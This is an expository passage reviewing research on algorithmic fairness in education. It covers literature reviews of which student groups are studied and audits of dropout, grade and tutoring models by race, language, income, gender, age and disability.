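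## What literature reviews found studied and neglected

There are many fairness measures, but most education researchers compare how well a model performs for men and women or for racial groups. Several literature reviews that counted the groups, tasks and measures studied found this broad pattern, although the reviews drew on different sets of papers and partly repeat one another.

### What each review counted

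The earliest review, *Who's learning?* (Paquette, Li and colleagues, 2020), addresses the most basic question, whether researchers record students' backgrounds at all. It covers the 385 full and short papers published from 2015 to 2019 in the main journal and conference of educational data mining, a field close to learning analytics. The reviewers judged that students' demographics could have mattered in 288 of these papers and recorded how researchers handled demographic information in each.

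*Algorithmic Bias in Education* (Baker and Hawn, 2021) describes 22 studies, all of which tested an algorithm on different groups of students. In the 2023 OECD chapter, Baker and colleagues added newer studies from a wiki that the Penn Center for Learning Analytics maintains, and gave the number of studies for each group. Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed 49 empirical papers on predictive bias in education, all published after 2010.

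For *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education*, McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh (2023) searched a computer science library, found 4,418 papers and kept the 62 that proposed an algorithm using data on students in higher education. They studied how researchers design such algorithms, whether or not the papers mentioned fairness. For *Debiasing Education Algorithms*, Idowu (2023) searched three databases for papers on algorithmic bias in education, found 3,424 records and kept 12 papers after a quality check. The broadest review, *FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also covers essay grading, course recommendations and the design of medical curricula.

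| Review | Years covered | Papers | Tasks | Student groups | Fairness measures | Gaps the reviewers name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paquette and colleagues | 2015–2019 | 385, with demographics relevant in 288 | Any analysis of student data | Age, education level, gender, race, income, location | Only whether authors tested models by group | Very few authors test models by group |
| Baker and Hawn | 2009–2021 | 22 | Dropout, grades, essay and speech scoring, detecting emotions | Mostly race, gender, nationality | Mostly performance gaps | Indigenous, transgender and religious-minority students; age; countries other than the US |
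| Baker and colleagues | 2009–2022 | Counts per group, no total | The same | The same, with more on language, income and parents' education | Performance gaps | The same, and data on group membership |
| Li and colleagues | After 2010 | 49 | Various | Protected attributes such as gender and age | Various | Shared data with protected attributes; tests on real students and instructors |
| McConvey and colleagues | 2012–2022 | 62 | Retention 19, grades 18, admissions 2, other 23 | Protected attributes as model inputs in 27 papers | Not counted | Effects of interventions; educational theory; a say for students and staff |
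| Idowu | 2015 onward | 12 | Dropout, grades, forum posts, recommendations | Gender 10, race 7, income or first-generation status 2, language 1, disability 1 | Gaps in accuracy or errors in 10 of 12 | Groups beyond race and gender; bias in the data; users' views |
| Chinta and colleagues | About ten years | No total | Grading, admissions, recommendations, curriculum design | Various | Various | Diverse datasets; balancing fairness and accuracy |

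The percentages in these reviews have different denominators. Idowu finds gender in ten of 12 papers, but all 12 were studies of bias. Paquette and colleagues find that 25 percent of papers report gender, counting every paper in their field that could have done so. A reader who wants to know how often anyone checks a prediction model for bias needs the second kind of figure.

### Most prediction research does not test for group differences

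Paquette and colleagues found that 207 of the 288 papers, or 72 percent, reported at least one fact about students' backgrounds. The most common were education level, in 59 percent of papers, and location, in 43 percent. An author can give both in a phrase such as "ninth graders in a suburban district" without asking students for any information. Authors reported more sensitive information less often. Gender appeared in 25 percent of papers, age in 19 percent, race in 9 percent and socioeconomic status in 5 percent.

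Only 44 papers, or 15 percent, did anything with the information. Twenty studied how background relates to learning, and 21 fed background variables into a model as inputs. Just five, or 2 percent, used them to check whether a model worked for different groups. (The text of the paper has four in one place, but its list of the papers has five.)

According to the same list, three of the five papers reported neither race nor gender, so they can only have tested their models across places or levels of education. One reported gender but not race, and Kai and colleagues' 2017 study of student retention in an online college program reported both. So of the 288 papers in five years, at most two can have tested a model across genders, and at most one across racial groups.

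The 21 papers that used background variables as inputs are an important comparison, because adding race to a model is easily mistaken for checking it for racial bias. The extra input may improve overall accuracy, but it may also lower the predicted grade of every student in a group that has done badly in the past, and nobody will notice unless someone compares the results by group. Baker and Hawn note that about half of the papers that analyzed demographics used them as inputs without testing the model by group.

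Testing models by demographic group has become more common since 2019. Li and colleagues describe an "explosion of attention" to predictive bias in education, and most of the studies in the newer reviews date from 2019 or later. Among earlier conference papers, the share that reported any demographic information rose from 59 percent in 2016 to 81 percent in 2019, but only two papers tested a model by group in 2015, one in each of the next three years, and none in 2019.

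McConvey and colleagues found ten earlier reviews of algorithms in higher education, nine of them about predicting student success. The reviews mostly compared the algorithms' inputs, methods and accuracy. Only one analyzed ethical issues, and it did so briefly.

### Dropout and grades dominate

Of the 62 algorithms in the 2023 review by McConvey and colleagues, 37 predicted either grades or retention. Seven gave course and program advice, four dealt with student services, and only two dealt with admissions. The rest covered engagement, automated assessment and institutional planning. Since about 2018, the balance has shifted slightly toward systems that advise students directly.

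Studies of bias also focus mostly on predicting student outcomes. Nine of the 12 papers Idowu reviewed deal with predicting dropout, grades, graduation or a similar outcome. The other three deal with forum posts, career recommendations and language tests.

One reason is that colleges already record students' grades and whether they graduated, so researchers can train and test a model on old records without collecting new data. Colleges have no such record of whether an adviser's recommendation was good. Admissions is especially hard to study because a college never sees the later grades of applicants it rejected. Researchers can get around this with national records, as Nielsen and colleagues did in Denmark, but few countries have comparable ones.

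### Race and gender, and much less on anyone else

The table below lists the OECD chapter's counts by group, which are the fullest. The last column shows how many of eight studies in Baker and Hawn's review tested each group. Those eight, out of 22 in the review, predict dropout, grades or graduation for college students or learners in online courses.

| Group | Studies of any educational algorithm, to 2022 | Of the eight studies of college or online outcomes, to 2021 |
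|---|---|---|
| Gender | 17 | 8 |
| Race or ethnicity | 16 | 6 |
| Parents' education | 5 | 3 |
| Income or socioeconomic status | 5 | 2 |
| First language | 4 | 0 |
| Disability | 2 | 1 |
| Rural or urban home | 2 | 0 |
| Military family | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 0 | 0 |

For several groups the evidence is thinner than the first column suggests, because much of it comes from software built for other tasks. All four studies of first language concern language tasks (writing essays, speaking, spelling and posting in forums). They are good evidence about those tasks, but little evidence about whether a dropout model that uses grades and logins overlooks students who study in their second language. The two studies of rural students tested software that detects boredom or frustration and software that classifies classroom talk. The one study of military families predicted high school graduation and admission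 test scores.

Two studies examined disability. Loukina and Buzick tested automated scoring of spoken English on people with speech impairments, and Riazy and colleagues tested predictions of course results for students with any self-declared disability. That broad category combines dyslexia, blindness, depression and chronic illness, which affect study in different ways and leave different patterns in click logs. Paquette and colleagues did not code for disability because so few papers mentioned it. They argue that a student with a learning disability effectively becomes a test subject for software that researchers have checked only on other people.

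The later comparisons by disability, from Verger and colleagues and from Kim and Kim, both used Open University records, so they add new measures and methods more than new students.

Age is the strangest gap. In Paquette and colleagues' sample, 56 papers reported students' ages and only 25 reported race. Many colleges enroll large numbers of adults who work or have children, and these students may well log in at odd hours or take fewer courses for reasons unrelated to risk. Yet Baker and Hawn, the OECD chapter, and Idowu found no studies of algorithmic bias by age.

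Baker and Hawn attribute the choice of groups partly to convenience, because colleges in the United States routinely collect census categories, and partly to which divisions people consider politically important. Convenience cannot be the whole explanation if age is easier to get than race and nobody tests it. Attention to race and gender probably owes at least as much to the long history of discrimination in American education. That history is a good reason to study race and gender, but it does not justify neglecting most other groups.

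Almost every study that Baker and Hawn found had authors who worked in the United States. The OECD chapter found no systematic study of racial bias in educational algorithms in Europe, and only three studies of gender from outside both the United States and Europe, one from Chile and two from Australia. Baker and Hawn mention categories that matter elsewhere but are missing from the research, such as Travellers in Britain, Kurdish families in Scandinavia and linguistic minorities in Spain, France and Italy.

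The categories researchers use are often very broad. Some studies combine Black, Latino and Indigenous students into one group of "underrepresented minorities" and compare it with white and Asian students together. Even a separate Asian American category groups the children of recent Cambodian refugees with third-generation Japanese Americans. A model could work badly for the first group and well for the second, and its average performance would look fine. Analyses usually leave out Indigenous students. The only study of them in Baker and Hawn's review had 44 in a sample of more than 14,000.

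The reviews hardly cover overlapping groups. Baker and Hawn consider only mutually exclusive groups, and the tables in both their review and Idowu's list each attribute separately, with no place for a study of Black women, for example. Testing each attribute separately can miss a large problem. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men drop out, and the model misses 40 of the Black women, 20 of the Black men, 20 of the white women and 40 of the white men. It then misses 30 percent of the dropouts in each gender and in each race. A researcher who tests gender and then race finds no gap, although the model misses twice as many Black women as Black men.

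In five of the 12 papers Idowu reviewed, researchers tested only one attribute, so they could not have found patterns involving combinations of attributes. Gardner and colleagues, who tested only gender, acknowledged that later work should look at several parts of a student's identity. The other seven papers covered two or more attributes, and most of the researchers had the data to combine them.

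### Little research on effects on students

The largest gap is in research on the effects of acting on predictions. Of the 62 papers in the 2023 review by McConvey and colleagues, only one considered whether the help that followed a prediction made any difference. The reviewers also looked for research comparing the students an algorithm identifies with those staff would have identified by traditional means, and found none. Only three papers involved students, advisers or other affected people in developing or evaluating the system, and all three were about advising students on courses and programs, not predicting dropout.

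Based on the papers on bias, Li and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether methods for making predictions fairer help students and instructors in real settings.

Idowu describes one study that went beyond measuring fairness and also asked users. Wang and colleagues built a system that recommends college majors, then removed gender bias from it. The new version was more accurate and fairer by the usual measures, but when more than 200 college students tried the system online, they preferred the biased version. Most participants were already at university and may have settled on a career, so the result may not hold for school leavers. It does show that users can prefer a system that scores as less fair on old data.

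### Why most studies compare performance

Ten of the 12 studies Idowu reviewed measured fairness by comparing a model's performance between groups, using ABROCA, error rates or accuracy. Of the other two, one compared the average prediction for each group and the other used counterfactual fairness. Performance parity, the requirement that a model predict equally well for every group, is attractive mainly because a researcher needs only three columns of data to test it: the model's predictions, the actual outcomes and each student's group.

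Comparing a prediction model's performance across groups requires its predictions, the recorded outcomes and group labels. Anyone who has built a model already has the first two, so Baker and colleagues describe the test as getting the group labels and then checking the model's performance for each group. The usual alternatives all require something that colleges do not keep. Individual fairness requires an agreed measure of how similar two students are, and counterfactual fairness requires a causal graph. To find out whether flagging students helps one group more than another, a researcher would need to know who received help, and would ideally have a comparison group that did not. Testing whether the recorded outcome is itself biased requires a better record to compare it with.

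Public datasets make fairness tests even easier to run. The Open University published anonymized records of course results and clicks in its online learning environment, along with each student's gender, age band, disability status and home-area deprivation. A widely used Portuguese dataset covers about 4,400 students at a polytechnic and records whether each one dropped out, along with gender, age at enrollment and special educational needs. A researcher with no connection to any college can download either one and finish a fairness test in an afternoon. Neither dataset records whether staff contacted a student because of a prediction, so researchers cannot use them to study how predictions affect students.

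These datasets also determine which groups researchers can compare. Much of the recent work on disability uses the Open University's records, which include a field for it. Public data has less influence outside papers that propose or compare measures, such as those by Le Quy, Verger, and Kim and their colleagues, which need data that others can check. Only two of Idowu's 12 studies used the best-known public education datasets. One used the Open University records along with data from a Chinese online platform, and the other used a survey of American law students. Most of the others relied on records from a single university, including Berkeley, George Mason and Monash. Performance parity is just as common in those studies, so the ease of the test must matter more than which datasets are available.

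Another reason is the influence of computer science. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that comparisons between groups became popular in machine learning, and that education researchers adopted them at the expense of other critical work, such as research on the ethics of allocating support by prediction. The paper traces this to an assumption in the work of Kizilcec and Lee that "the innovation is beneficial in general", which leaves researchers only to distribute the benefits fairly. A researcher who starts from that assumption has no reason to ask whether an early warning system should exist. Kizilcec and Lee note that most common fairness measures concern model learning, the second of their three stages.

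Drawing on a historical study by Hutchinson and Mitchell, Baker and Hawn recount how researchers on standardized testing wrote many formal definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. By the mid-1970s, the researchers had found that the definitions often conflicted and that there was no principled way to choose between them. Some worried that this work might distract from more direct efforts against inequality. Green and colleagues have recently made much the same objection to fairness measures for algorithms, arguing that a number that looks objective lets decision-makers avoid harder questions about what the system does.

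The objection has force, but performance tests can still lead to better procedures for the groups a program has harmed. Researchers found that a program for scoring essays in the Test of English as a Foreign Language rated speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Spanish lower than human graders did, relative to other test takers. The test's developer changed its procedure in response. A person and the program now both score each essay, and if the scores differ substantially, a second person reads it. If the two people agree, the program's score does not count. The comparison led to this change because there were human scores to compare with and the developer was willing to act. Dropout prediction often has neither an independent standard nor anyone with a duty to respond.

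Some incentives discourage even the simple test of comparing a model's performance across groups of students. In the United States, as Baker and colleagues explain, a researcher may need parents' consent to collect demographic data but no consent to do the study without it, so the study that cannot detect bias is easier to do. Vendors may also avoid publishing a gap in their product's performance because it gives competitors something to use and may attract lawsuits. Privacy rules can also discourage testing if they forbid keeping data on students' identity, or require its deletion before anyone knows who graduated. Baker and colleagues want governments to require large providers to publish tests by group, perhaps for any system with more than about 1,000 active users. That would produce many more studies of performance parity, but would not by itself add evidence about what happens to students.

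### How reliable the counts are

The reviews are not fully independent of one another. Ryan Baker co-wrote three of them, and the OECD chapter grew out of his review with Hawn. Seven of the 12 papers Idowu reviewed are also among the 22 in Baker and Hawn's review, and nine appear in the OECD chapter. Idowu and Baker both conclude that research concentrates on race and gender, but they draw largely on the same studies. Paquette and colleagues and McConvey and colleagues provide more independent evidence, because they counted papers that had not been selected for their focus on bias.

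Reviews also double-count some papers. The OECD chapter gives a total of 20 studies of categories other than race, gender and nationality, 15 of them in the United States. Both figures add up the counts for each category, so a paper that tests two categories counts twice. Baker and Hawn describe two papers by Yu and colleagues under both parents' education and socioeconomic status. The total therefore represents fewer than 20 separate research projects.

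Reviewers also classify the same paper differently. Idowu counts a 2019 paper by Loukina and colleagues on scoring language tests as the only study of disability in the sample. Baker and Hawn discuss that paper under native language, because it compares test takers from six countries, and they cite a different paper, from 2017, for speech impairments. If they are right, none of Idowu's 12 papers examined disability and two examined language. One such error hardly affects the figures for gender, but it can create or erase a category when the counts are only one or two. Idowu worked alone, and one author coded the 62 papers in the review by McConvey and colleagues. Paquette and colleagues had two people code 75 papers separately and reported good agreement, although it was lower for race than for gender or age.

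The number of papers a reviewer finds depends heavily on the search. Behera, Trivedi and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence and higher education*, found 25 articles from 2019 to 2023 on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in higher education. *Toward Equitable and Socially Just Artificial Intelligence in Education*, a scoping review presented in April 2026, covers 79 studies of equity and social justice from 2020 to June 2025. Idowu counted 12, but he kept only papers that met at least three of four quality criteria, one of which was considering fairness while developing the algorithm. Paquette and colleagues deliberately left out learning analytics venues, so their 385 papers don't include the study of 44 online courses by Gardner and colleagues, which appeared at a learning analytics conference in 2019. The true share of researchers who tested for bias in those years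 was therefore probably somewhat above 2 percent.

Most of the reviews also mix schools with universities, and prediction with other uses. Of Baker and Hawn's 22 studies, eight concern college and online outcomes, seven concern the scoring of writing or speech, and most of the rest concern schools. A general statement such as "algorithms work less well for Black and Latino students" therefore combines findings on essay scoring, high school dropout and college grades, which differ in their data, the students they cover and the consequences of an error. Combining them was reasonable when there were only a handful of papers of each kind. But the eight studies are the most relevant to a college that wants to know whether its early warning system is likely to be biased, and for most student characteristics other than race and gender, three or fewer of them apply.

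Unpublished results are harder to account for. The six newer American studies of race that Baker and colleagues added in 2023 often found smaller gaps than the earlier ten. Baker and colleagues suggest that researchers may earlier have left small gaps unpublished, in which case the first studies would show larger gaps than the typical system has, or that the newer studies may cover a wider range of settings. The counts don't show which explanation is right, and the answer affects how much weight the individual audits deserve.

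## What audits found for different groups of students

Audit findings are most consistent on race in the United States, where models wrongly flag Black and Hispanic students as at risk more often than white and Asian students, and less often miss those who are at risk. Gaps by gender, age and family background are usually smaller and often reverse from one course, subject or measure to another.

### Race and ethnicity

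*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024; preprint January 2023) is one of the fullest audits by race. It used data from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, which followed a nationally representative sample of Americans who were in tenth grade that year, and included only students who went on to four-year colleges. The predicted outcome was whether a student had a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school. The 27 inputs included demographic details, family circumstances, grades and features of the student's high school. The dataset covers 15,244 students, but the main results use only those with complete records.

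The researchers trained a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and a support vector machine on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. On average, 77 percent of the predictions were right, and no model was significantly more accurate than the others. The table gives the random forest's results, counting a prediction of "no degree" as a flag.

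| Group | No degree after eight years | Flagged | Wrongly flagged rate | Missed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 27% | 11% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 28% | 16% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 39% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 44% | 40% | 19% | 33% |

The model underestimated Black and Hispanic students' chances of earning a degree and overestimated those of white and Asian students. Among students who earned a degree, it predicted failure for 19 percent of Black students and 12 percent of white students. Among students who did not earn one, it predicted success for 33 percent of Black students and 65 percent of white students.

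The lower accuracy that Gándara and colleagues describe for Black and Hispanic students holds among students who graduated, but not for each group as a whole. Combining the error rates with each group's graduation rate gives an overall accuracy of roughly 76 percent for Hispanic and Asian students, 75 percent for Black students and 73 percent for white students. The model's flags were also more reliable for Black students: about 74 percent of those flagged did not graduate, compared with just over half of flagged white students. The audit is therefore good evidence that the model's errors differ by group, but not that it works worse overall for minority students.

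Part of the difference follows from the unequal graduation rates, by the result Kleinberg and colleagues proved. If a larger share of a group's past students failed to graduate, its successful students will tend to get higher risk scores too. Turning scores into flags then widens the difference. Black students were 16 percentage points more likely than white students not to graduate, but the model was 24 points more likely to flag them. A cut-off can do this because it treats a student just past it the same as one far past it.

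Gándara and colleagues point out that these errors would make Black and Hispanic applicants lose places if a college used the model for admission, but would bring enrolled Black and Hispanic students extra contact from advisers if the college used it as an early warning system. The early warning system would also miss most of the white and Asian students who were going to leave. Students might welcome the extra contact, but the researchers warn that staff could come to treat minority students as likely to fail.

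The exact size of the gaps is uncertain. The Brookings article *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* appears to describe the same analysis but gives missed rates of 61 percent for white students, 68 percent for Asian students, 32 percent for Hispanic students and 39 percent for Black students. These rates differ from the journal's by four to six points, though the groups are in the same order. The gaps also varied much more between random splits of the data for the smaller groups than for white students.

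Gándara and colleagues also grouped white and Asian students and compared them with all other students, as many earlier studies had done. This comparison still showed a gap, but it hid that logistic regression and the support vector machine treated Black students less favorably than Hispanic students.

Most earlier research found similar patterns. The 2019 study *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions* found a higher missed rate and a lower wrongly flagged rate for white students at one public university, and the reverse for Hispanic students. In 2020, Yu and colleagues predicted college grades from several kinds of data. Their model wrongly flagged at least one of the Black, Hispanic or international groups more often, except when it used only click counts from the learning management system. That exception is probably little evidence in favor of click data, since a model with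 weak inputs is less able to tell any students apart. A 2021 study of dropout at a large research university also found gaps between underrepresented minorities and a combined group of white and Asian students.

However, a 2019 study by Christie and colleagues, cited in *Unbias me!* (Rzepka, Fernsel and colleagues, 2023), found no difference by race in a dropout model, and Baker and colleagues noted that newer American studies often found smaller gaps than earlier ones. The students in the Gándara study were due to finish high school in 2004, and later evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Kim and Kim (2025) included race only for a much-studied dataset of law students that they used as a baseline, and the large 2026 audit of tutoring software described below had no data on race. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the racial gap in wrong flags fairly well, but not its size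 in a system that an American college uses today.

### Four attempts to narrow the racial gaps

Gándara and colleagues then tried four bias mitigation methods on the same data. All four work with only two groups, so the researchers had to label one set of students privileged and the rest unprivileged. They report the results mainly for the random forest.

Reweighting changes how much each past student counts during training. A student counts for more if that combination of group and outcome is rarer than it would be if group and outcome were unrelated:

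weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the invented college with groups A and B, 800 of the 1,200 students succeed, but only half of group B does. Reweighting would give a successful student in B a weight of 0.67 / 0.50, or about 1.3, and a dropout in B about 0.7. Reweighting barely changed the gaps for the random forest. Gándara and colleagues infer that a shortage of successful minority students in the training data is not a key source of the bias. Reweighting helped somewhat more with logistic regression and the support vector machine.

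The second method, called the disparate impact remover, alters the inputs other than race. Native language and family composition, for example, may reveal a student's race, so the method shifts their values until the racial groups' distributions overlap. This noticeably reduced the gaps for Black students and narrowed the difference in wrong flags between white students and the others. It did little to correct the model's overly optimistic predictions for Asian students, and it did not equalize the share of students flagged in each racial group.

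Exponentiated gradient reduction trains the model repeatedly, changing the weights of the examples each time to bring the model closer to a fairness requirement. It was the most effective method overall. It narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four of the researchers' measures but did not close them. Successful Hispanic students gained more from it than successful Black students did.

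The last method, a meta fair classifier, trains a second model to correct the first one's predictions. It reduced the gaps in error rates for Black and Hispanic students but not the gap in the share of students flagged. Its error gaps also varied more across random splits of the data. Part of the improvement came from identifying more white students who would not graduate, so in an early warning system the extra offers of help would go to white students.

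The first three methods lowered accuracy by one or two points. The meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is hard to explain. A fairness requirement limits which rules a model can learn, so it should not normally make a well-tuned model far more accurate. The corrected and uncorrected models may have differed in other ways, in which case it is unclear how much of the improvement in accuracy or fairness came from the requirement.

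Gándara and colleagues did not try changing predictions after training, for example by giving each group its own threshold. They considered this more controversial and less likely to be used in education.

### Predictions made before classes start

In a study from Japan, the students whom models wrongly flag in the American data face the opposite problem. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues used logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting to predict which of 2,457 students who entered an urban private university in 2016 and 2017 would have a first-term grade average below 2.0. The models used information the university had around the time students arrived, including gender, age, department, home prefecture, high school grades, high school ranking and placement test scores. Japanese institutions rarely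 collect race, family income or whether a student's parents went to college, so the study cannot test for the gaps found between those groups in the United States.

The researchers compared a group they class as at risk with a lower-risk group. AUC was lower for the at-risk group, so the model was worse at telling which of its members would get low grades. The model was also miscalibrated, but only for at-risk students with low risk scores, whose risk it underestimated. For example, if 50 at-risk students each had a score of 10 percent, the college would expect five low grades and would probably contact none of the students, but ten might get low grades. This error affects at-risk students who otherwise look safe, and they miss help they need.

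Collecting more information was a possible remedy. All first-year students at the university take a commercial test of general skills about three weeks into term, which gives 33 scores for abilities such as problem-solving and teamwork. Adding these scores raised AUC slightly for both groups, but the gap between the groups remained and calibration hardly improved. A college could instead wait for midterm grades and attendance records, but help would start later.

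The gap does not appear in every prediction made this early. In *Predicting Early Dropout*, Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021) predicted dropout and underperformance among undergraduates from demographics, high school and admission grade, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78. They report "some equity" between groups in AUC and in the generalized missed rate, which is based on risk scores instead of flags. It is the average of 1 minus the risk score among students who went on to drop out, so a dropout scored at 30 percent counts as 0.7. They make no such claim about wrong flags, the error with the most consistent racial gap in American studies. Nielsen and colleagues likewise found their Danish admission models about as fair as the existing criteria.

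### First language and family background

The most detailed audit of differences by first language and parents' education is *Fairness of In-session Dropout Prediction* (2022), by Rzepka, Simbeck and colleagues. They studied a website where pupils in German-speaking classes do spelling and grammar homework. An exercise starts with ten sentences and grows to 60 or more as a pupil makes mistakes. After each sentence, a model predicts whether the pupil will leave before finishing, so that the site could step in. The researchers tested a neural network, a decision tree and a method that compares each pupil with the most similar past cases. The best was right up to 87 percent of the time.

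The models learned from 181,792 sessions by 52,032 users in March and April 2020. The website recorded gender, while the other characteristics came from a voluntary survey that 2,749 users answered. The table shows how error rates differed between groups across all three models and all stages of a session.

| Comparison | Wrongly flagged rate | Missed rate |
|---|---|---|
| First language not German, against German | 2 to 6 points lower | 1 to 3 points lower |
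| Neither parent finished high school, against at least one | From 3 points lower to 5 points higher, then 11 to 13 points higher from sentence 50 | 0 to 3 points lower |
| Fewer than 10 books at home, against more than 100 | 7 to 21 points lower | 2 to 7 points lower |
| Girls, against boys | From 2 points lower to 5 points higher, then 8 to 16 points higher from sentence 40 | 0 to 3 points higher |

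Contrary to what a reader might expect, the models made fewer errors of both kinds for pupils whose first language was not German and for pupils with very few books at home. But late in a session, the models wrongly flagged more pupils whose parents had not finished high school, and their AUC for these pupils was about 6 points lower. Books at home and parents' education are both common measures of family background, so an audit that used only one of them could have reported a bias for or against disadvantaged pupils, depending on which one it used.

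If the website responds to a flag by setting easier exercises, a wrong flag would hold back a pupil who was doing well. A pupil who is wrongly left unflagged gives up without any help. Rzepka and colleagues consider the two errors about equally bad in a school, unlike in a college early warning system, where a wrong flag mostly wastes an adviser's time.

The largest gaps appear late in a session. Rzepka and colleagues note that the models become more accurate as a pupil answers more sentences, and suggest that fairness declines as accuracy improves. But the sample also changes, because pupils who make no mistakes finish after ten sentences. The sessions still running at sentence 50 are fewer and come from pupils who make many mistakes. The book comparison is also less reliable because only 149 survey respondents had fewer than ten books, compared with 1,092 who had more than 100. The 21-point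 gap may therefore be much larger than the true difference.

The choice of model made little difference to the gaps. *Unbias me!*, the 2023 follow-up, reduced them for every characteristic except books at home.

### Free school meals and online tutors

The income gap in tutoring software is small but much more certain. The main evidence is *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a September 2026 audit of knowledge tracing, which tutoring software uses to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The researchers trained four kinds of neural network on two public datasets. One contains 15.9 million answers by 118,971 pupils to multiple-choice questions on Eedi, a mathematics platform. The other, from the Open University, contains 166,875 assignment results from 19,822 students. Because students passed nearly all those assignments, the researchers counted a result as correct only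 if it scored at least 70 out of 100.

The researchers calculated ABROCA for each group against the largest group with the same characteristic. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the group labels among the students 200 times. The share of shuffles that gave a gap at least as large as the real one is roughly the p-value. At the usual 5 percent level, about two of their 44 tests would look significant even if no gaps existed, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 44, and counts only the tests up to that rank as significant.

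| Comparison | Dataset | ABROCA across the four models | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free school meals or similar support, against none | Eedi | 0.018 to 0.023 | All four models |
| Gender | Eedi | 0.002 to 0.004 | None or negligible |
| Gender | Open University | 0.015 to 0.019 | Three of four models |
| Over 35, against 35 and under | Open University | 0.014 to 0.017 | None |
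| Poorer home area, against middling | Open University | 0.004 to 0.005 | None |

For pupils who qualified for free school meals, AUC was 1.8 to 2.3 points lower. The AUC gap almost equals ABROCA, so the ROC curve for poorer pupils lay below the other curve nearly everywhere. Even with an ABROCA of 0.018, error rates at a 50 percent cut-off differed by about 9 points. The models also predicted a correct answer about 11 points less often for poorer pupils, who actually answered correctly only 7 points less often. In the American graduation data, the predicted gap was also wider than the actual one. A tutor that acts on such predictions would probably keep some poorer pupils on material they already know, though the researchers did not study what tutors do.

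The most accurate model had the largest gap. Its AUC on Eedi was 0.807, compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the other models, and its ABROCA was 0.023, compared with 0.018. When the researchers removed the component that estimates each question's difficulty, AUC fell to 0.766 and ABROCA to 0.018. Retraining the full model from three random starting points changed ABROCA by no more than 0.0003, so chance in training does not explain the difference. Gardner and colleagues found no link between accuracy and ABROCA across 44 online courses, but they compared whole models. This experiment changed one part of one model, so it is stronger evidence that a particular improvement can help some students more than others.

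An average gap can hide larger gaps in particular topics. The researchers tested the same model on 195 mathematical skills and found a median ABROCA of 0.029 per skill. Shuffled labels gave a median of 0.018 because the samples were small. The gap was significant for at most 39 skills, and the largest was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. The comparisons cover only some pupils, because 71 percent of those on Eedi had no record of whether they qualified for free meals.

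Older tutoring software gave more reassuring results. In a 2024 audit, Zambrano and colleagues found nearly equal performance across demographic groups for Bayesian knowledge tracing, a simpler statistical method, and for software that detects careless mistakes. The 2026 results involved different models and students, so they do not show that this finding was wrong, but it does not carry over to newer models. A 2025 finding by Stinar and colleagues about Bayesian knowledge tracing still holds. They compared pupils of different reading ability on a commercial tutor and found small gaps overall but large ones for individual skills.

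### Gender

Gender is the most studied characteristic and gives the least consistent results. Gardner and colleagues in 2019 and Hu and Rangwala in 2020 both reported that gaps varied by course, and newer studies support this finding. The 2026 audit, using identical methods, found a significant gender gap at the Open University, where AUC was lower for women, but little or no gap on Eedi.

Even within one set of records, the gender gap depended on which assignments the researchers counted as correct. They repeated the Open University audit with three pass marks:

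| Score needed to count as correct | ABROCA for gender | Result before correcting for many tests |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the official pass mark) | 0.032 to 0.039 | Significant for all four models |
| 60 | 0.007 to 0.014 | Not significant for any |
| 70 | 0.015 to 0.019 | Significant for all four models |

An auditor who chose 60 would have reported no gender gap, and one who chose 40 would have reported a gap about twice the size of the main result. The comparison by poverty of the home area also changed, from no gap at 70 to an ABROCA between 0.032 and 0.039 for all four models at 40.

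Gender differences in predictions can also vary by subject. Kim and Kim found that their ordinary models for Portuguese school pupils tended to predict marks below 10 out of 20 for girls in mathematics and higher marks for boys. In Portuguese, the models more often predicted marks above 10 for girls. Kim and Kim describe the mathematics predictions as underestimates, but their plots do not compare predictions with the marks pupils went on to get, so the pattern may partly reflect a real difference in marks.

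Some comparisons found little difference by gender. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested tutoring models that withhold a prediction when their confidence is low, so that a difficult case could go to a teacher. The researchers set the models to withhold about 20 percent of predictions. On the Eedi data, the rate was 19 to 22 percent for girls, for boys and for pupils who gave no gender. Teachers would therefore receive uncertain cases at similar rates for each group, though the remaining predictions could still be more accurate for one group than another.

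When audits find a gap in model performance, the predictions are often worse for women and girls, as in the long spelling sessions and at the Open University. However, this is not a general rule, so a college can't assume it holds for its own model without testing it.

### Age, disability and overlapping groups

Earlier reviews found no studies of bias by age, but the 2026 audit tested for it. At the Open University, ABROCA between students over 35 and younger students was significant for all four models before the correction and for none afterward. On Eedi, the most accurate model's AUC was 1.7 points higher for children under 13 than for pupils of 16 and over. Removing the question-difficulty component nearly eliminated this gap, and the other models' gaps were at most 0.3 points. None of these tests concerned dropout, so they don't show whether an early warning system treats adult college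 students fairly.

The models in *Knowing When to Defer* also declined to predict more often for older pupils, 22 to 29 percent of the time in Years 9 to 11 compared with 15 to 18 percent in Years 5 to 8. The researchers attribute this to the harder mathematics that older pupils study and do not consider it unfair. That explanation is plausible, but a teacher who received the uncertain cases would still have to review more of them for older pupils.

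Findings on disability conflict, even though they come from the same university. In 2020, Riazy and colleagues found that models predicting which Open University students were at risk performed worse for those with a declared disability. Kim and Kim's models gave disabled students slightly higher scores than other students. The 2026 audit found no significant gap in any of its models, but those models predicted individual assignment results instead of course outcomes. Only 327 students in its test data had a declared disability, with about seven predictions each. That is enough data to make a very large gap unlikely, but a moderate one could easily go undetected.

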